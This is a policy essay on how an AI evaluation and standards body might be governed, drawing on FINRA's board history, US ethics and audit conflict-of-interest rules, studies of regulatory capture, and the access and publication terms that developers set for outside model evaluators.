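FINRA's public majority grew out of a price-fixing scandal at its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which then owned the Nasdaq stock market. For many stocks, Nasdaq dealers avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250 to a quarter-dollar gap, but $125 to a gap of an eighth. Academics worked out that the dealers were colluding. NASD turned out to have known the facts for some time and done nothing to protect the public, according to Stoltmann and Edwards in *FINRA Governance Review*.

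On 8 August 1996 the SEC found that NASD had failed to oversee Nasdaq properly and that dealers had unduly influenced NASD's regulatory work. The settlement contained 14 undertakings, including independent representation on the board and an internal audit function that reported to a committee with a public and non-industry majority. NASD agreed to a majority of "non-industry" governors, a looser category than "public". The by-laws FINRA adopted when it was formed in 2007 require public governors to outnumber industry governors.

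FINRA now wants to reverse that requirement. *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026), from the small news blog Bureaucracy Times, describes a proposal filed on 2 November for a board of 13 to 20 members. Industry governors would outnumber public governors by one or two, and the chief executive would keep a separate seat. Industry could also hold majorities on the executive, finance, nominating and regulatory policy committees, while the audit committee would keep its public majority. Governors could serve nine years in a row instead of six.

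FINRA argues that the new board would be more efficient, include a wider range of firms and make better use of industry expertise. It also says the danger has receded. NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, so the regulator no longer owns the market whose dealers it oversees. Professional staff decide which cases to bring, separate panels hear them, and the SEC supervises the whole organisation.

The sale of Nasdaq removed a serious conflict of interest, but brokers still pay for FINRA and benefit if it is lenient with them. FINRA could add seats for different kinds of firm without giving industry a majority. Its staff may be professional, but they work for a chief executive whom the board hires. SEC supervision is a stronger safeguard for FINRA's rules, which need SEC approval, than for how the board runs itself. Stoltmann and Edwards cite a 2012 report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit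 arm of Congress, which found that the SEC had conducted "limited or no oversight" of FINRA's governance. The SEC had checked the mix of governors from time to time but had not examined their conflicts of interest.

The change to the nominating committee may matter more than the board majority. An industry-majority committee would nominate the public governors and an industry-majority board would appoint them, so within a few years every public governor could owe their seat to industry votes.

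Investors' lawyers had complained about FINRA's direction before it filed the proposal. At a House hearing in March, a witness named Shaw testified for the Public Investors Arbitration Bar Association (PIABA), whose members represent investors in claims against brokers. Shaw accused FINRA of "securities industry appeasement", according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (2026), and said it had narrowed the pool of arbitrators without asking for public comment. In a statement carried by Mondo Visione, PIABA also listed the independence of FINRA's board among its concerns.

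The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page lists the by-law changes as SR-FINRA-2026-024. The SEC published them on 10 November with a comment deadline of 4 December, and had announced no decision by 25 November. It normally has 45 days from official publication to approve a proposal, reject it or open longer proceedings, and can extend that to 90, so a first decision could come around the end of December. FINRA has applied separately for release from the 1996 undertaking on board composition, and presumably needs the SEC to approve both the by-law changes and the release.

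Whatever the SEC decides, an AI law that called for a board "like FINRA's" could produce one with an industry majority. Congress could avoid this by requiring a public majority in the law itself, so that the organisation could not ask its supervisor to remove it.

### Public governors with industry ties

In composition drift, a board keeps its formal public majority while more and more of its public governors come from the industry or invest in it. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, because the rules define "public" loosely.

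FINRA's by-laws treat people as industry governors if they have worked for a broker within the past year. Someone with a 30-year career in brokerage can therefore fill a public seat a year after leaving, provided they have no "material business relationship" with a broker. The by-laws do not define "material". The current public governors include a former chief financial officer of Piper Sandler and a retired chief information officer of Morgan Stanley, both large securities firms. They also include two former directors of the SEC's trading and markets division, a former head of the Ontario Securities Commission and the general counsel of a Texas teachers' pension fund.

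Stoltmann and Edwards, writing for PIABA in about 2017, objected to 5 of FINRA's 13 public governors at the time. One was co-chief executive of Bridgewater, the world's largest hedge fund. FINRA's own rules would have barred her from serving as a public arbitrator in a dispute between an investor and a broker, yet she could serve as a public governor. Another governor owned about $1.3 million of shares in Blackstone, an investment group with brokerage subsidiaries that FINRA regulates.

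The chairman, William Heyman, had joined NASD's board as an industry governor. NASD reclassified him as "non-industry" in 2005 and "public" in 2006, although he worked for the insurer Travelers throughout. He also sat on the board of a bank that owned a brokerage firm.

If all five had voted with industry, a public majority of 13–10 would have become an industry majority of 15–8, but Stoltmann and Edwards documented only their ties and not how they voted. Someone who spent years at a brokerage may know where the problems are, and a retired executive with no further ambitions may be freer to criticise than a professor hoping for a consulting contract. PIABA's preferred candidates included a lawyer who had spent his career representing investors, and such lawyers have their own interest in rules that make claims easier to win.

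A similar definition in AI would let in many people with a stake in the outcome. A researcher could leave a developer, wait a year and become a public governor while still owning its shares. An academic whose laboratory runs on a developer's free credits might also qualify, as might an investor in a company that rents chips to developers. A better definition would cover shares, research funding and close business partners as well as recent jobs. Excluding everyone who has ever worked for a developer would remove many of the people who understand frontier models, so the board could instead limit former developer staff to a minority of the public seats.

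### Whether a public majority changes decisions

FINRA's history offers little evidence on whether a public majority makes a regulator stricter. NASD changed its board while carrying out the other undertakings under close SEC scrutiny, so any improvement after 1996 could have had several causes. There was also no similar regulator with an unchanged board to compare it with. The research that Stoltmann and Edwards cite concerns company directors, who tend to challenge managers less when they sit on too many boards, but a regulator's board has a different job.

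The complaints at the March hearing are a reason not to expect too much from a public majority. FINRA made the changes that PIABA calls appeasement while public governors still outnumbered industry governors. Composition drift could explain this, but so could outside pressure. Shaw suggested that FINRA was trying to survive lawsuits and Project 2025, a conservative policy plan that proposed abolishing FINRA and moving its work to the SEC. Public governors who feared for FINRA's existence might vote for concessions even if they had no industry ties.

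If the SEC approves the new board, researchers could compare the rules and penalties that FINRA adopts before and after, allowing for the changes it had already begun making to its rulebook. Published votes would make the comparison much easier, because they would show how often public and industry governors disagreed and which public governors voted with the industry side.

### Boards for an AI standards body

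Hassabis has not said how many seats his independent experts and open-source representatives would have, or who would choose them. It is also unclear whether the open-source representatives would count towards the independent majority he wants, since some companies that release open models are large developers. Suppose a 13-member board had five seats for developers, two for open-source representatives and six for independent experts. Independents would hold eight seats if the open-source members counted as independent, but only six, one short of a majority, if those members worked for companies that the body regulated.

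Thomas's much more detailed proposal would have member developers elect the industry governors, so that no company could use a seat of its own to push for rules that hurt its rivals. Each founding developer might need its own seat until membership passed a threshold set in law. Unlike Hassabis, Thomas would exclude companies that deploy open-weight models from governing the organisation and have them answer to the government supervisor instead.

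Elections may not disperse power much when there are few voters. FINRA has thousands of member firms, whereas a frontier AI body might start with six. If each of the six could vote on all five industry seats, four companies that agreed on a list of candidates could win every seat. Some developers also own shares in others, which makes voting blocs more likely. Reserving a seat for smaller developers, as FINRA does for small brokers, would at least keep newcomers from being shut out.

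Under Thomas's plan, independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. All governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. These rules would shield governors from dismissal by the president, but would do less to protect a narrow independent majority from industry. If the board had seven independent and five industry governors serving five-year terms, an average of 1.4 independent seats would open each year. The two seats needed to reverse the majority would therefore open within about a year and a half.

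The choice of new governors matters more than the length of their terms. Thomas would look for people with judgement, political skill and experience of holding the powerful to account, more like activist investors than eminent scientists. These are sensible criteria if governors approve rules and settle disputes while technical staff design the tests. But a board with no technical experts might struggle to tell when developers or its own staff were presenting a preference as a technical necessity.

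### An industry veto over independent governors

The most unusual part of Thomas's plan is how it fills the independent seats. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose candidates, and each would need the support of most industry governors and most sitting independent governors. The supervisor could then veto the choice. Thomas argues that this would produce independent governors whom industry respects.

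Suppose industry governors can veto appointments, and ten candidates have different strictness scores, from 1 for the most lenient to 10 for the strictest. The independent governors score 7 on average and will accept anyone up to three points more lenient than themselves, so they approve candidates scoring 4 or higher. Industry governors approve candidates scoring 6 or lower. Without the veto, candidates scoring 4 to 10 are acceptable, and their average score is 7. The veto limits the pool to candidates scoring 4 to 6, which lowers the average to 5.

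Over time the effect could grow. If the new independent governors scored 5 on average and were just as tolerant, they would approve candidates from 2 upward, so the acceptable range would run from 2 to 6 and average 4. The nominating committee could prevent this by always proposing someone who scores 6, but it would have to know exactly how strict a candidate industry would tolerate.

Under Thomas's plan, the rule would not produce balance. Industry could keep out the strictest independents, but the independents could not reject the most lenient industry governors, because developers would elect those governors without needing the independents' approval. The rule would also give industry more power than it has at FINRA today, where the public governors can appoint a new public governor over the objections of all ten industry governors if the chief executive sides with them. On an AI board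 with five industry governors, three could block any candidate.

Developers might not use the veto as a bloc. Thomas expects each of them to want its rivals scrutinised, and Amodei wants a federal agency that can block releases, so Anthropic might support a stricter candidate than other companies. A veto could also keep out someone unqualified or hostile to the industry. But developers are most likely to unite against candidates who would make testing slower and more expensive for all of them, and those may be the candidates the public most needs. The nominating committee would probably stop proposing such people once it expected developers to veto them, so there would be no record of a veto.

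Thomas does not say what happens after a rejection. If the seat stayed empty, industry could gain by rejecting every candidate, since three vacancies in independent seats would turn a 7–5 independent majority into a 4–5 minority. Under FINRA's by-laws, governors stay until a successor takes over. If an AI body had the same rule, rejecting a strict candidate would leave the previous independent governor in place. That governor could then be tempted to block successors too, so the extension would need a time limit.

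Another approach is to let people outside the board choose its members. When FINRA was being created in 2007, the Massachusetts securities regulator argued that investors' representatives should pick the public governors, and suggested groups such as the Consumer Federation of America and the retirees' organisation AARP. In AI, it is less obvious whom such groups should represent, since almost anyone could be harmed by a dangerous model. Many civil society groups in the field also share a few large donors.

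A limited veto would keep much of the benefit that Thomas wants. Industry governors could reject two candidates for each vacancy, publishing their reasons, and then the independent governors would decide alone. This would let industry stop an unsuitable appointment, but if the committee had three strict and well-qualified candidates, industry would have to accept one of them.

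## Recusal, divestment and cooling-off rules

However a board or testing panel chooses its members, some of them will have ties to the developers they judge. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for a developer, own shares in one or may want to join one. Government ethics offices, accounting firms and medical journals have long dealt with ties like these, and they rely on five main tools.

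An evaluator who owns shares in the developer she is about to assess can disclose them, which lets her continue and leaves readers to decide how far to trust her. She can instead recuse herself, stepping aside from that decision while keeping her post, or sell the shares (divestment), which ends the conflict. Divestment can't resolve a conflict that comes from a past job, so rules for former employees usually impose a cooling-off period, a required gap between working for a developer and judging it, in either order. A waiver allows an evaluator to take part despite a conflict, often because her expertise is hard to replace.

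### What triggers the existing rules

Section 208 of the federal criminal code, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), bars US officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Officials who break this rule can go to prison. The interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner or an outside employer count as the official's own, as do those of any company with which the official is negotiating a job. The law also covers part-time government advisers.

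Under the Office of Government Ethics' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009), an official may take part in a decision while owning up to $15,000 of publicly traded shares in the companies directly involved. If the official also owns shares in companies that the decision merely affects, the combined limit is $25,000. Diversified funds have no limit. For funds that concentrate on one industry, the limit is $50,000, according to the office's *Sector Mutual and Exchange Traded Funds (Sector Funds)*. Shares in a private company are not exempt, whatever their value.

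A separate regulation, 5 CFR 2635.502, covers personal and business relationships. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), officials should stay out of a case if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality. The listed triggers include having worked for a party to the case within the past year. An ethics official can still authorise someone to take part if the government's need for them outweighs the damage to public confidence. The factors include how much discretion the job involves and how hard it would be to reassign the work, but expressly exclude the person's reputation for honesty.

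The regulation gives the example of a new SEC employee who has just left a brokerage. The employee might have to stay out of an insider-trading investigation of that brokerage, but could perhaps review one of its routine filings.

The one-year rule applies only to matters that involve specific parties, whereas section 208 also covers rules aimed at a small, identifiable group of companies, such as meat packers. Section 208 would probably cover a pass threshold that applied to six frontier developers, so an official with a large holding in one of them would have to stay out of setting it. An official who had left the same company a month earlier and kept no shares could still help set the threshold. An AI standards body could close this gap by extending its cooling-off rule to any standard that affects only a few companies.

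The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 restricts whole accounting firms as well as individuals. A firm may not audit a listed company if one of the company's top financial executives worked on its audit at that firm within the previous year. The act also bars auditors from selling a client some other services, such as bookkeeping, and requires the lead partner to rotate off the audit after five years. SEC rules prohibit members of the audit team from owning any of the client's shares directly, and prohibit a client's former employees from auditing any period in which they worked there.

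The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel to advise on general-purpose models. Article 68 requires panel members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and to declare their interests publicly. The European Commission's AI Office must have procedures for managing conflicts of interest. The Act doesn't specify a shareholding limit or a cooling-off period after previous employment, so much depends on how the office applies it.

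None of these rules would automatically bind a private AI evaluator in the US. Section 208 covers government staff, and the Sarbanes–Oxley limits cover financial audits. A body modelled on FINRA would have to write its own rules, or Congress would have to put them in the law that created it.

### A nine-member panel judging developer A

Nine experts must decide whether developer A's new model is safe to release. Five have no ties to any developer. Of the other four, one owns $40,000 of A's shares, one has $200,000 in a broad index fund that includes A, one owns $20,000 of a rival's shares, and one left A eight months ago and kept no shares. A and the rival are both publicly traded.

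| Panel member | Rules for US officials | Rules for US financial auditors | EU AI Act's scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns A's shares | Must recuse, sell enough to get down to $15,000, or obtain a waiver | Cannot work on the audit while owning any | Unlikely to count as independent |
| Holds an index fund | May take part | May take part unless the indirect stake in A is material | Would probably declare it and take part |
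| Owns a rival's shares | May take part, because the holding is below $25,000 | May take part | Unlikely to count as independent, since the Act covers any provider |
| Left A eight months ago | Must recuse for four more months unless authorised | Cannot audit any period in which they worked for A | No fixed period; the AI Office would decide |

Under the rules for US officials, seven members remain: the five without ties, the index-fund holder and the rival's shareholder. If the rival were a private company, its shares would lose their exemption and six members would remain.

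The quorum determines whether seven members are enough. If six must be present, the panel can proceed with one absence but not two. The voting rule matters just as much. If blocking a release takes five votes, a majority of the full panel, five of the seven remaining members must agree to block it, and each recusal has the same effect as a vote for A. If approving a release takes five votes, each recusal works against A. Requiring a majority of the members eligible to vote, with a minimum number present, avoids both problems.

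The panel also needs a way to replace members who recuse themselves. It could vet a few alternates in advance and choose among them by lot, so that neither the chair nor the developer picks the substitute. Without alternates, the developer could shrink the panel by approaching its strictest members about jobs, since any member who showed interest would have to recuse. Federal ethics rules partly address this by letting officials continue their work if they promptly reject an unsolicited offer.

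The rival's shareholder is the hardest member to justify keeping. A harsh finding could delay A's model and send customers to the rival. If the rival's shares rose by 5%, this member would gain $1,000, which is probably too little to affect their vote. Someone with $2 million of the same shares would gain $100,000. If the other six members split evenly, the rival's shareholder would cast the deciding vote.

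The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology count ties to the maker of a competing product as conflicts of interest, as Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. A medical panellist with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. On the AI panel, this rule would leave six voters, who could split three to three, so an alternate would be useful even though the panel would still have a quorum.

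Officials can have large stakes in rivals of the companies they make decisions about. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, pushed to ban Anthropic from government business. According to a report by The Lever, relayed by Gizmodo, the financial disclosure he filed when he took office listed between $2 million and $10 million of stock in Perplexity, an Anthropic rival. The disclosure does not show that the shares affected his position on Anthropic.

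### Whether financial ties change votes

The best evidence comes from the outside experts who advise the FDA on new drugs. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) analysed 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company behind the drug had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors were not significantly more likely to vote in the company's favour than members with no ties.

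If a member without ties is equally likely to vote either way, those odds give a member with ties a 60% chance of voting for the company, and someone on its advisory board an 83% chance. The effect on the final decision is smaller, because one vote rarely settles it. If the other eight members of a nine-member panel are each equally likely to vote either way, they split evenly 27% of the time. A ninth member with ties would then raise the company's chance of winning by about 3 percentage points, and one on its advisory board would raise it by about 9. These figures leave out persuasion, so they may understate the influence of a respected member who speaks early.

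*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (Lurie et al., 2006) found that removing members with conflicts would have made most votes less favourable to the drug under review, but would not have changed which side won.

Neither study shows that money changed anyone's mind, since companies may recruit experts who already favor their drugs. The FDA had also excluded some people with serious conflicts before the votes, so the worst cases may be missing from the data. Still, Pham-Kanter's result for members with ties on both sides somewhat supports keeping the index-fund holder on the panel, because a fund that owns A and its competitors gains little when one takes business from another.

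### Jobs before and after an evaluation

A potential future employer may influence an evaluator more than a former one. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied US patent examiners who later joined firms whose applications they had handled. They compared how each examiner treated the future employer with how the same examiner treated other firms, and with how other examiners treated that employer. Examiners granted roughly 13% to 18% more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other potential employers, and the resulting patents received fewer citations, which suggests that they were weaker.

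Career prospects can also make regulators stricter. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who later left for private law firms tended to have won tougher outcomes at the SEC, such as larger damages relative to investors' losses. Law firms want to hire people who have shown they can win, so ambitious SEC lawyers have a reason to be aggressive. The study could not rule out favours in some groups of cases.

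These findings are compatible if the effect depends on what the next employer wants. A developer that needs people to attack its models may prefer an evaluator with a record of finding serious flaws. But an evaluator who is already negotiating for a job with the developer under assessment has an obvious reason not to embarrass it. Rules that apply during job negotiations would therefore cover the worst cases without barring evaluators from later working for developers.

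AI evaluators do not always recuse themselves at that point. Bak-Coleman, citing METR's disclosures, reports that METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, includes a question about whether staff also work for the developer. METR answered "No", which was correct because the question covers current jobs and not pending ones. Under section 208, a federal official in the same position would have had to step aside or obtain a waiver.

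The same question does not cover recent jobs. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on evaluations and infrastructure for a METR report that covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his former job. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, which asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

People also leave public evaluators for developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, stepped down shortly after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and later joined Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Nothing suggests that the prospect of this job influenced her work. US law generally restricts former officials' dealings with their old agency more than their choice of employer.

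### The KPMG leak

A departing evaluator can take confidential information to a new employer, as well as goodwill. In 2015 KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, was doing badly in inspections by the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It hired a PCAOB official, who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits the regulator planned to inspect that year. A second PCAOB employee moved to KPMG and stayed in touch with a former colleague, who passed on inspection plans in 2016 and 2017 while hoping for a job at the firm.

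Senior KPMG staff used the 2016 list to review the selected audits again and improve the paperwork before inspectors arrived. The scheme came to light in 2017, after a KPMG partner learned of the latest leak and reported it. Prosecutors charged six people in January 2018. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its staff on internal training exams.

A one-year cooling-off period would probably have made the 2015 inspection list useless to KPMG, because the inspections would have been over before the official could start work there. It would not have stopped the later leaks, which came from someone still at the regulator. To prevent those, the regulator would have had to make staff report job applications and then cut off applicants' access to the relevant files.

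In AI, the equivalent secret is a set of private test questions. A developer that obtained them could train its next model to pass without making it safer. Replacing the questions whenever a tester leaves for a developer would protect the test even if the tester remembered all the old ones, and it may be easier than enforcing a promise to keep quiet. But writing new questions costs money, and experts need a long time to write good tests of dangerous biology.

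A cooling-off period that paid five departing evaluators to wait a year before joining a developer would cost $5 million, at Thomas's benchmark of $1 million a year for a good AI engineer. An unpaid one would make evaluation a less attractive job, particularly for young researchers. Nguyen and colleagues want conflict rules that make evaluation a profession rather than a stop on the way to a frontier company. That requires good long-term jobs as well as restrictions on leaving.

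### How disclosure can make advice worse

Disclosure is the cheapest of the five tools, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had volunteers guess the value of jars of coins they saw only briefly and from a distance. An adviser who had examined each jar closely gave them a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. One group of volunteers learned that their adviser earned more when the guess was high.

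Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Advisers may have exaggerated more after disclosure because they expected listeners to discount their advice, or because the warning made exaggeration feel fair. Listeners discounted the advice, but not enough, and they made worse guesses and earned less money than listeners who were not told about the conflict.

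A guessing game among students differs greatly from a technical audit, because an AI evaluator has a professional reputation to protect and other experts can check some of the work. But like the volunteers, a customer who reads that a tester owns shares in the developer can't tell from the disclosure how much to adjust the result. Disclosure works better when it goes to someone who can act on it before testing starts, such as an official who can assign a different tester.

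### Waivers and leave from a developer

Waivers are meant for valuable experts with minor conflicts. Section 208 allows one if the appointing official decides in writing, in advance, that the interest is not substantial enough to affect the person's work. For members of federal advisory committees, the official only has to certify that the need for the person outweighs the potential conflict. Anyone can ask for a copy of either kind of waiver, though agencies may withhold parts of it.

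An official who wants to appoint someone may be too willing to grant that person an ethics waiver. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, received ethics waivers in 2025. He had sold some technology holdings, but public documents showed that he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public (2025). Kathleen Clark, a government ethics specialist, said these were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous analysis. An AI standards body could have an ethics officer who played no part in the appointment decide whether to grant a waiver, and could publish each waiver before the appointee starts work.

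The US government has also made it easier for technology workers to serve without giving up their shares. Its Tech Force programme recruits people who take one or two years of unpaid leave from their companies. Many have restricted stock units, shares that an employee receives in instalments for staying with the company. The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concluded that recruits can generally keep receiving these shares while working for the government, because they are pay for earlier work.

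The opinion considers shares that vest in equal quarterly instalments over three years. At an unchanged share price, a recruit with a $300,000 award would receive $100,000 of it during a year in government. The opinion assumes that recruits will recuse themselves from anything that affects their company. It also assumes a large, publicly traded employer and does not cover start-ups. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reports that the partner companies include OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI, however, was private when the department issued the opinion.

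Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told Nextgov/FCW that advising on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" in that administration. OPM, the government's personnel office, replies that almost anyone worth recruiting has stock-based pay of this kind and that making them forfeit it would be unworkable. Both points apply to an AI evaluator that borrows staff from developers. A borrowed engineer could safely build shared testing software, but recusal would do little good if nearly every task affected the engineer's home company.

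Recusal is also harder for people at the top. When Matt Clifford, who chairs a UK government-backed innovation agency, took a senior policy job at Anthropic, the company said he would recuse himself from any matters involving Anthropic (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). It added that the agency's executive, not its chair, decides procurement and programme spending. A chair can sit out a vote on Anthropic, but broader choices about which kinds of AI work to support may affect the company even when Anthropic isn't mentioned.

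### Shares that nobody can sell

Divestment is possible only if the holder can sell. Many former employees of frontier developers hold private shares, which they can usually sell only with the company's permission or when it arranges a sale, so the developer keeps some power over them after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used its exit agreements to threaten departing staff with the loss of vested equity if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public, but a developer can still decide who takes part in its next share sale.

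Stock-market listings would make divestment easier, because listed shares are easy to sell once any initial ban on sales by insiders ends. Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing on 1 June 2026, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Tax is another obstacle. Federal officials whose agency directs them to sell can often defer the tax on their gains, but employees of private evaluators have no such relief. Congress could extend it to them if it wanted more former developer staff to become evaluators.

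Brundage and colleagues try to write rules that leave enough people eligible to conduct audits. Their main recommendation is that individual auditors should have no direct financial stake in a company they assess. A footnote relaxes this so that only lead auditors would have to be free of direct equity in the developer, and other team members could keep their shares if they disclosed them.

That compromise keeps scarce experts available but relies heavily on the lead auditor. A specialist who owns $2 million of A's shares could run the only test for a dangerous biological ability, and a lead without the same training might not notice that the test was too easy. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead could serve as a front for a subcontractor who does the work. They recommend that leads sign their findings, a practice that research has linked to better results in financial audits.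 A stronger rule would also bar shareholders from running any test that could decide the outcome by itself, unless someone without shares repeated it.

Their equity rule for lead auditors does not cover shares in rivals, and extending it would shrink the pool of eligible auditors. Suppose there are 60 qualified auditors, and 24 of them own private shares, with four shareholders for each of six developers. If auditors are barred only from auditing a company they own shares in, 56 are available for each audit. If the rule also covered rivals, none of the 24 shareholders could audit any of the developers, leaving 36. A reasonable compromise would bar people with shares in a rival from leading the audit or making the final judgement, but let them do work that others can check.

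When a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving recent employees a narrow technical role on a larger audit. The former employee on the nine-member panel could, for example, explain how A's monitoring software works and then leave before the panel deliberates. This seems better than excluding someone who knows where A's records are and which of its claims need closer checking. The role has to stay narrow in practice, because someone who chooses the tests or drafts the conclusions is acting as a lead auditor, whatever their title.

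### What evaluators publish about their own conflicts

Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, requires people to recuse themselves from evaluating a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it (*Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated 3 November 2026). Interests held through a spouse or dependent also count. Staff, board members and some contractors must report potential conflicts if they carry out or oversee an evaluation. Transluce itself holds no equity in developers.

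Transluce's policy would remove the member of the nine-person panel who owns $40,000 of A's shares if that amount counted as "significant", a term the policy does not define. The member who owns shares in the rival and the former employee would have to report their ties if these could create a conflict, but the policy does not require either to recuse themselves and sets no cooling-off period. Transluce could still remove them case by case or have someone review their work more closely.

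Transluce also discloses that in 2025 it received 32% of its revenue as donations from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, although it took nothing from the companies themselves. METR has a stricter funding policy and refuses such donations, but the job talks during its Anthropic assessment show that a strict funding policy does not settle who should work on a particular evaluation.

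SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest disclosure policy, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The lack of a policy matters more for SaferAI than for some other evaluators because of its ties to Anthropic.

The field's shared rules focus on organisations. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that frontier companies do not own or govern and that have no other significant business with them. It rules out payment that depends on the findings. It asks evaluators to "disclose and mitigate" other conflicts, which leaves each evaluator to decide when someone who used to work for a frontier company, or owns shares in one, should step aside.

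Common standards would be useful because the same people move among these organisations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) notes that a METR board member was previously a founding adviser at Transluce, and that the head of another evaluator, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Such connections are hard to avoid because the field is small (the Forum has twelve members), but a public register of past jobs and current shareholdings would at least make them easy to find.

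Recusing individual employees cannot fix a conflict of interest that affects the whole evaluator. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of the outside assessors working inside OpenAI. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has the stake, every Goodfire employee who assesses OpenAI works for a company partly owned by OpenAI's competitor. Goodfire could disclose the stake, Anthropic could sell it, or OpenAI could have a second assessor without ties to either company repeat the most important tests.

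## Confidentiality and control over access to models

An evaluator can recuse everyone with a conflict of interest and still depend on the developer for access to its unreleased model. Suppose a non-profit funded entirely by foundations wants to test a new model's hacking skills before release, free of charge. It has no payment from the developer to lose, but it has to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the model, and from then on the developer controls much of what happens before the report is published.

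### From the contract to the first test

Developers negotiate most of these agreements privately and, as Brundage and colleagues note, can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. OpenAI is a partial exception because it has published excerpts from its contracts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

The developer decides how deeply the evaluator can examine the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators can only send the model prompts and read its responses, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own examples. White-box access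 lets them examine all the model's internal workings.

Evaluators may also need a "helpful-only" version of the model, which answers even harmful requests. Without it, they can't tell whether a model that refuses to write attack code lacks the skill or has only learned to refuse. OpenAI says it gave cybersecurity and biosafety testers versions of GPT-5 with and without safety measures, and let several organisations read the model's reasoning.

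Evaluators also need information about the developer's own tests. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI assured METR that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That is better than nothing, but with a full set of internal reports, METR could have checked this for itself.

Outside evaluators often have little time. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators can rarely design new tests or rerun ones that failed. Longer access can delay a release, though, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that the evaluator is testing an outdated version.

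Donating computing power gives the developer another way to affect the result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which models attempted simulated cyberattacks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the highest budget. A developer that donated only enough credits for the smaller budget could make its model look much less capable without interfering in the test.

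Until recently, outside evaluators usually saw a model only when it was nearly finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the most serious risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's.

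Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside evaluators different levels of access. Anthropic has given six METR employees workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged two months earlier. Evaluators who work inside a company can see far more than visitors can, including far more information that the company may not want them to publish.

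### What the evaluator may publish

The terms OpenAI released in November 2025 allow testers to use their work for non-commercial research but require OpenAI's written approval before they publish anything. OpenAI's confidential information includes its unreleased models, everything those models produce, the testers' own results and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that it never makes payment depend on the findings. It points to reports on its models that METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular published after such a review. But the published excerpts of the agreement do not limit OpenAI to refusing approval over confidentiality or factual accuracy.

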